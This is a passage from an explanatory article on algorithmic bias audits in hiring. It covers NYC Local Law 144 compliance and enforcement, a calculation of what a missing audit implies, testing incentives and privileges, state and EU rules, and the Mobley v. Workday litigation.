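These tests do not measure what happens to people the program wrongly lists. The laboratory did not study whether operators catch the errors, and the Home Office has published no count of wrongful investigations by race. The Home Office says manual checks reduce the risk, and it has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. It has also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the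 National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Results that have carried over

At least one of pymetrics's clean results, the comparison of men and women, held up in use. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of them and against men in 0.1%. The affected positions received less than 1% of women's applications. Perhaps men and women play the games alike whatever job they want, which would make a mismatch between the applicants and the bias group matter less.

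That reassurance does not apply to Black women. About 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, a higher share than for Black applicants as a whole. The company did not test combinations of race and sex before release, so it had no result for Black women that could have predicted their outcomes in use.

In face recognition, the direction of the bias has carried over between tests. Black women had high rates of false matches in both the American and the British tests of Cognitec's products, but the size of the gap depended on the version, the threshold and the pictures. When outsiders tested the mitigation system for Meta's housing advertisements, their results roughly matched the compliance figures. The same software had much less effect on job advertisements, which those figures did not cover.

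An audit result is therefore most likely to predict outcomes in use when the auditor tests the version in use, at the real cut-off, on people like those the system will assess, and reports results separately for each group and job. For the insurer, an audit of last month's claims analyst applicants at its cut-off of 75 would be a reasonable guide to next month's results if enough people applied. The vendor's average over all its customers would not be a reasonable guide, even if it covered four million applications.

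## What it means that no audit has been run

The claims analyst also applies to a second insurer, which has no bias audit on its careers page. She can't tell from this whether the company has something to hide, doesn't use screening software, or has one of several more ordinary reasons for not posting an audit.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

| Situation | What happened | What evidence exists |
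|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Nobody compared how the tool treats different groups | No results, though the company may hold records that would produce them |
| Tested privately | The vendor or employer ran its own check, perhaps through its lawyers | Results that only the company has seen |
| Audited but unpublished | An independent auditor finished the work and the employer withheld it | A full audit report |
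| Judged outside the law | The employer decided that its tool did not need an audit | Anything from nothing to a full audit |

An insurer that is withholding an audit may know whether women do worse under its program, but one that has never tested the program doesn't.

A New York City employer that has published no audit may or may not be breaking the law. A private check does not satisfy Local Law 144, but the law covers only tools that carry enough weight in a hiring or promotion decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

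### The search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law, 155 students at Cornell University went looking for audits as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found at 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates:

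| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 95% may not have broken the law. If no audit was found, the employer might use no such tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have withheld a finished audit to reduce its legal risk, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Students who found no audit had clicked through 19 pages on average.

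Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law applies to the employer. Because the term describes only what the public knows, it doesn't establish whether the employer broke the law. The researchers could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many employers the law covered.

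They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though nobody checked whether they were right. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. So few replies can't show how common each explanation is, but they suggest that many employers would say the law doesn't cover them.

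There is some evidence that companies have withheld audits. In interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold. These are auditors' impressions, unsupported by counts. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took its audit down before their search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have taken the audit down because it stopped using the tool.

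The audits that employers did publish looked very good. Wright and colleagues write that 96% of published audit reports had ratios above 0.8, but that is the share of individual impact ratios, not of audits. It also seems slightly too low, since they count nine low ratios out of 386, which would put 98% above the threshold. Using that count, the chance that an audit with 20 ratios contains at least one low one is about 38%, compared with 56% using the 96% figure.

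### What the state found when it checked the city

On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP, the department responsible for enforcement, had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

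The 17 are potential violations, and several could belong to the same company. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

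All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review did not test whether employers that had not published one were breaking the law. But if the city missed most of the apparent problems in documents it had, it probably did no better with audits that employers had not posted.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and the complaints system worked badly. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance. We can infer little from that about how many employers complied, since applicants seldom know that a program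 scored them.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that DCWP has the power to look for violations on its own but rarely uses it. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

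DCWP has become more aggressive since January 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over. His first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the department had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's main interests. WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public.

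The City Council has not yet changed the duty to audit. Hoodline reports that a bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change what private employers must do.

### What an applicant can infer from a missing audit

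Whether a missing audit is a bad sign depends mostly on how many companies run audits at all. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools and half of them put some group at a real disadvantage. An audit flags 70% of the tools with a disparity and, by mistake, 10% of the others. Employers publish 80% of the audits that a tool passes and 10% of those that it fails. If every tool has an audit, the results are:

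| | Tools with a disparity | Tools without one |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 500 |
| Failed, audit published | 35 | 5 |
| Failed, audit withheld | 315 | 45 |
| Passed, audit published | 120 | 360 |
| Passed, audit withheld | 30 | 90 |
| No published audit | 345 | 135 |

Of the 480 tools with no published audit, 345 (72%) have a disparity. An applicant who initially put the chance of a disparity at 50% would have good reason to be suspicious of a tool with no published audit.

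The published audits would also overstate the pass rate. Tools passed in 480 of the 520 published audits, or 92%, although only 60% of all the tools passed. A quarter of the published passes would be for tools that do have a disparity.

Now suppose that companies never audit 950 of the 1,000 tools, and that half of those 950 have a disparity. Of the other 50 tools, about 24 have a withheld audit, and 17 of those have a disparity. Among all 974 tools without a published audit, about 492 (50.5%) have a disparity, so the applicant learns almost nothing from the missing audit.

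The general rule for updating the odds is:

odds after = odds before × (share of tools with a disparity that have no published audit ÷ share of tools without a disparity that have none)

If everyone audits, the multiplier is 0.69 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.6. If 95% never do, it is 0.985 ÷ 0.964, or about 1.02. These are the results for several rates of auditing:

| Share of tools audited | Chance of a disparity when no audit is published |
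|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 5% | 50.5% |

The last row still leaves an even chance of a disparity, so it is not reassuring. That figure comes from the starting assumption. Someone who initially put the chance at 20% would still put it at about 20%.

The calculation holds only if companies are equally likely to audit tools with and without a disparity, but a vendor that suspects a problem may avoid looking for one. If companies audit 8% of the tools without a disparity and only 2% of those with one, a missing audit raises the chance of a disparity to just 51%, because nearly all the tools without a disparity also lack a published audit.

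The assumption that employers publish only a tenth of failing audits may also be too harsh. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers evidently publish results that look bad. If they published half of the failing audits, the 72% figure would fall to 64%.

An applicant learns more if she knows that an employer commissioned an audit and did not publish it. She can then ignore the companies that never tested, and the 72% figure applies. For the same reason, it is more suspicious when an employer takes down an audit, or publishes none when most of its competitors do. The analyst has no such information about the second insurer, so the missing audit should barely change her opinion of it.

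### Why companies avoid testing

A company that tests its program creates a document that a rejected applicant could use in court. Suppose the second insurer receives an audit with a ratio of 0.7 for women. If publishing it adds two percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit that would cost $2 million, publication costs the insurer $40,000 on average. If the insurer withholds the audit, the city could fine it up to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Withholding is cheaper unless the chance of the full fine is above about 7%, and the city's record suggests the chance has been much lower.

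Wright and colleagues argue that lawsuits can cost far more than the fines, but the settlement they cite was smaller than the maximum fine. In that case, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle federal claims over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That was an unusually plain case of discrimination at one company, though, and a suit on behalf of thousands of applicants could cost much more. The federal retreat from disparate impact cases has removed one source of risk, but applicants and states can still sue.

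Even an employer that passes an audit has a reason not to publish the results, because a ratio above 0.8 does not prevent a lawsuit and the figures might help the plaintiff. DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of existing audits, so that an employer can fix problems "before they become enforcement liabilities". That may help an employer comply, but it also keeps the lawyers' findings private.

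An employer willing to run an audit may also lack the data, either because it has never asked applicants about their race or sex or because the vendor holds the scores. New York can't easily make the vendor help because, as Wright and colleagues point out, a city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

Outside New York City, few employers have to commission a bias audit of this kind. Some commission one anyway to reassure customers or get ahead of competitors, and auditors market their services to companies that the law doesn't cover. One employer in the Cornell search posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool did not need to be audited.

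### Whether the law should protect companies that test themselves

If testing is legally risky, lawmakers could reduce the risk in two ways. A safe harbour would limit a company's liability for problems that it discloses. A privilege would keep the results of a self-test out of court, whether or not the company disclosed them to anyone else.

Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has said whether employers would have a safe harbour for audits that a city or state requires. Without one, New York asks employers to publish figures that others may use to sue them. An employer that tests its program and finds a disparity is in a worse legal position than one that never tests, although only the employer that tested can fix the problem.

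Since 1996, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given lenders a limited privilege over the results of voluntary self-tests, provided that they take steps to correct any likely violation they find. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of invented applicants to a branch. It does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files, and a lender loses it by using the results in its own defence. Title VII has no equivalent provision. If it had one on the same terms, the insurer could protect a paired test on names but not the impact ratios from its real applicants.

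The argument against a privilege for internal tests is that the company holds nearly all the evidence. A rejected applicant can't see the scores, so an internal test may be the best proof she can get. Under a broad privilege, the insurer could learn that its program turns away qualified women, keep using it, and withhold the proof from the women who sue. It could also run several tests, advertise the best one and claim the privilege for the rest, which would make d-hacking even harder to detect.

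A privilege would probably lead to more testing but not to more published failures. In the example with 1,000 tools, it might shift conditions from those in the table's last row towards those in the first, where a missing audit is a bad sign but the applicant still can't see the result. A safe harbour tied to publication would do more for applicants, because a company would have to publish its findings to get protection.

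A narrow version of either would answer most of the objections. The company would keep its protection only while it was fixing the problem, and would lose it if it advertised a favourable result from the same series of tests. The protection would cover the company's analysis but not the underlying scores and decisions, so an applicant's own expert could still calculate the ratios. The protection should also expire, because a company that still had a disparity two years after finding it would have a weak claim to special treatment.

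### The legal weight of not testing

Some states treat a failure to test as evidence against a company even though they don't require an audit. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment, in force since October 1, 2025, do this most directly by making evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it covered, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that has never tested isn't automatically liable, but it has no testing to cite in its defence. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it may be worse off. State scrutiny was tightening by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

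On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state relied on ordinary consumer protection and fair lending law (Metrey, *No AI Law?*, 2025), so other states may not need a law about AI to bring a similar case.

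The attorney general also alleged actual harm. One of Earnest's models used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. A graduate who had always paid her bills could lose points because other people from her college had defaulted. The attorney general said that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to be penalised this way. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. A test for disparate impact could have revealed the problem with the default rate before it affected anyone's loan.

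Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. The settlement was an assurance made in place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), so no court ruled on the allegations. Because the allegations were so varied, the settlement also doesn't show how much of the $2.5 million was for not testing.

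New York State has amended its human rights law on disparate impact, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives matter under the amended law, as they do under Title VII. The city's law doesn't require employers who publish a low ratio to act on it, but they may have to defend that ratio under the state law.

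Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess its impact and run a programme to manage its risks. Both these companies and the developers would have had to take care to avoid discrimination. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, so companies never had to carry out the assessments.

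The replacement removes the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of care, as the advocacy group EPIC explains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). From January 1, 2027, companies will instead have to tell people when automated technology has materially influenced an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down will be able to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. These rights could help the claims analyst if the program had misread her résumé, but she could not use them to find out whether it gives women lower scores, because that requires a comparison with other applicants.

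Companies in Colorado still have some reason to test. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the official summary of the bill as introduced describes how courts should divide fault between developers and the companies that use their tools (Colorado General Assembly). The new law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor or employer that can't pass the cost on has more to gain from finding a disparity early.

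The European Union has kept its requirements but postponed them. Its AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, and developers will have to examine their data for possible bias and document how the system works. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the first high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027. Until then, one can infer little about a European vendor from the absence of that documentation. Even afterwards, the Act won't require a published table of impact ratios like New York's.

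### Mobley v. Workday

An applicant can bring a discrimination claim without a published audit. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software had screened him out of jobs at many companies because of his race, age and disability. Workday sells the software but isn't the employer, so he had to explain why it should be liable. In 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

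In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. She said the main question was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. But Lin found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports.

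Workday can challenge that grouping again after both sides exchange evidence. Its argument has some force, because the same software can produce a large disparity at one employer and none at another, as the pymetrics records show. But Workday and its customers have the data to measure those differences. People had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from law firms in the case.

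In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal law against age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin disagreed. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the rest of the case was decided, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse her, which would end the age claim under federal law.

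On June 22, 2026, she dismissed part of the case but allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had linked these claims to the state by alleging that Workday designs, develops and runs its screening tools from there. California's 2025 regulations interpret the same law, so whether and how well Workday tested its tools could become relevant, at least for applications made after the regulations took effect.

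These rulings depended on what the plaintiffs had alleged and which laws apply, not on audit results, and none decided whether Workday's software discriminates. A New York audit would not have settled the age claim, because it doesn't have to cover age. To prove a disparate impact on older applicants, the plaintiffs will need records of how the software scored people of different ages. A lawsuit lets them demand those records, which an ordinary applicant can't do.
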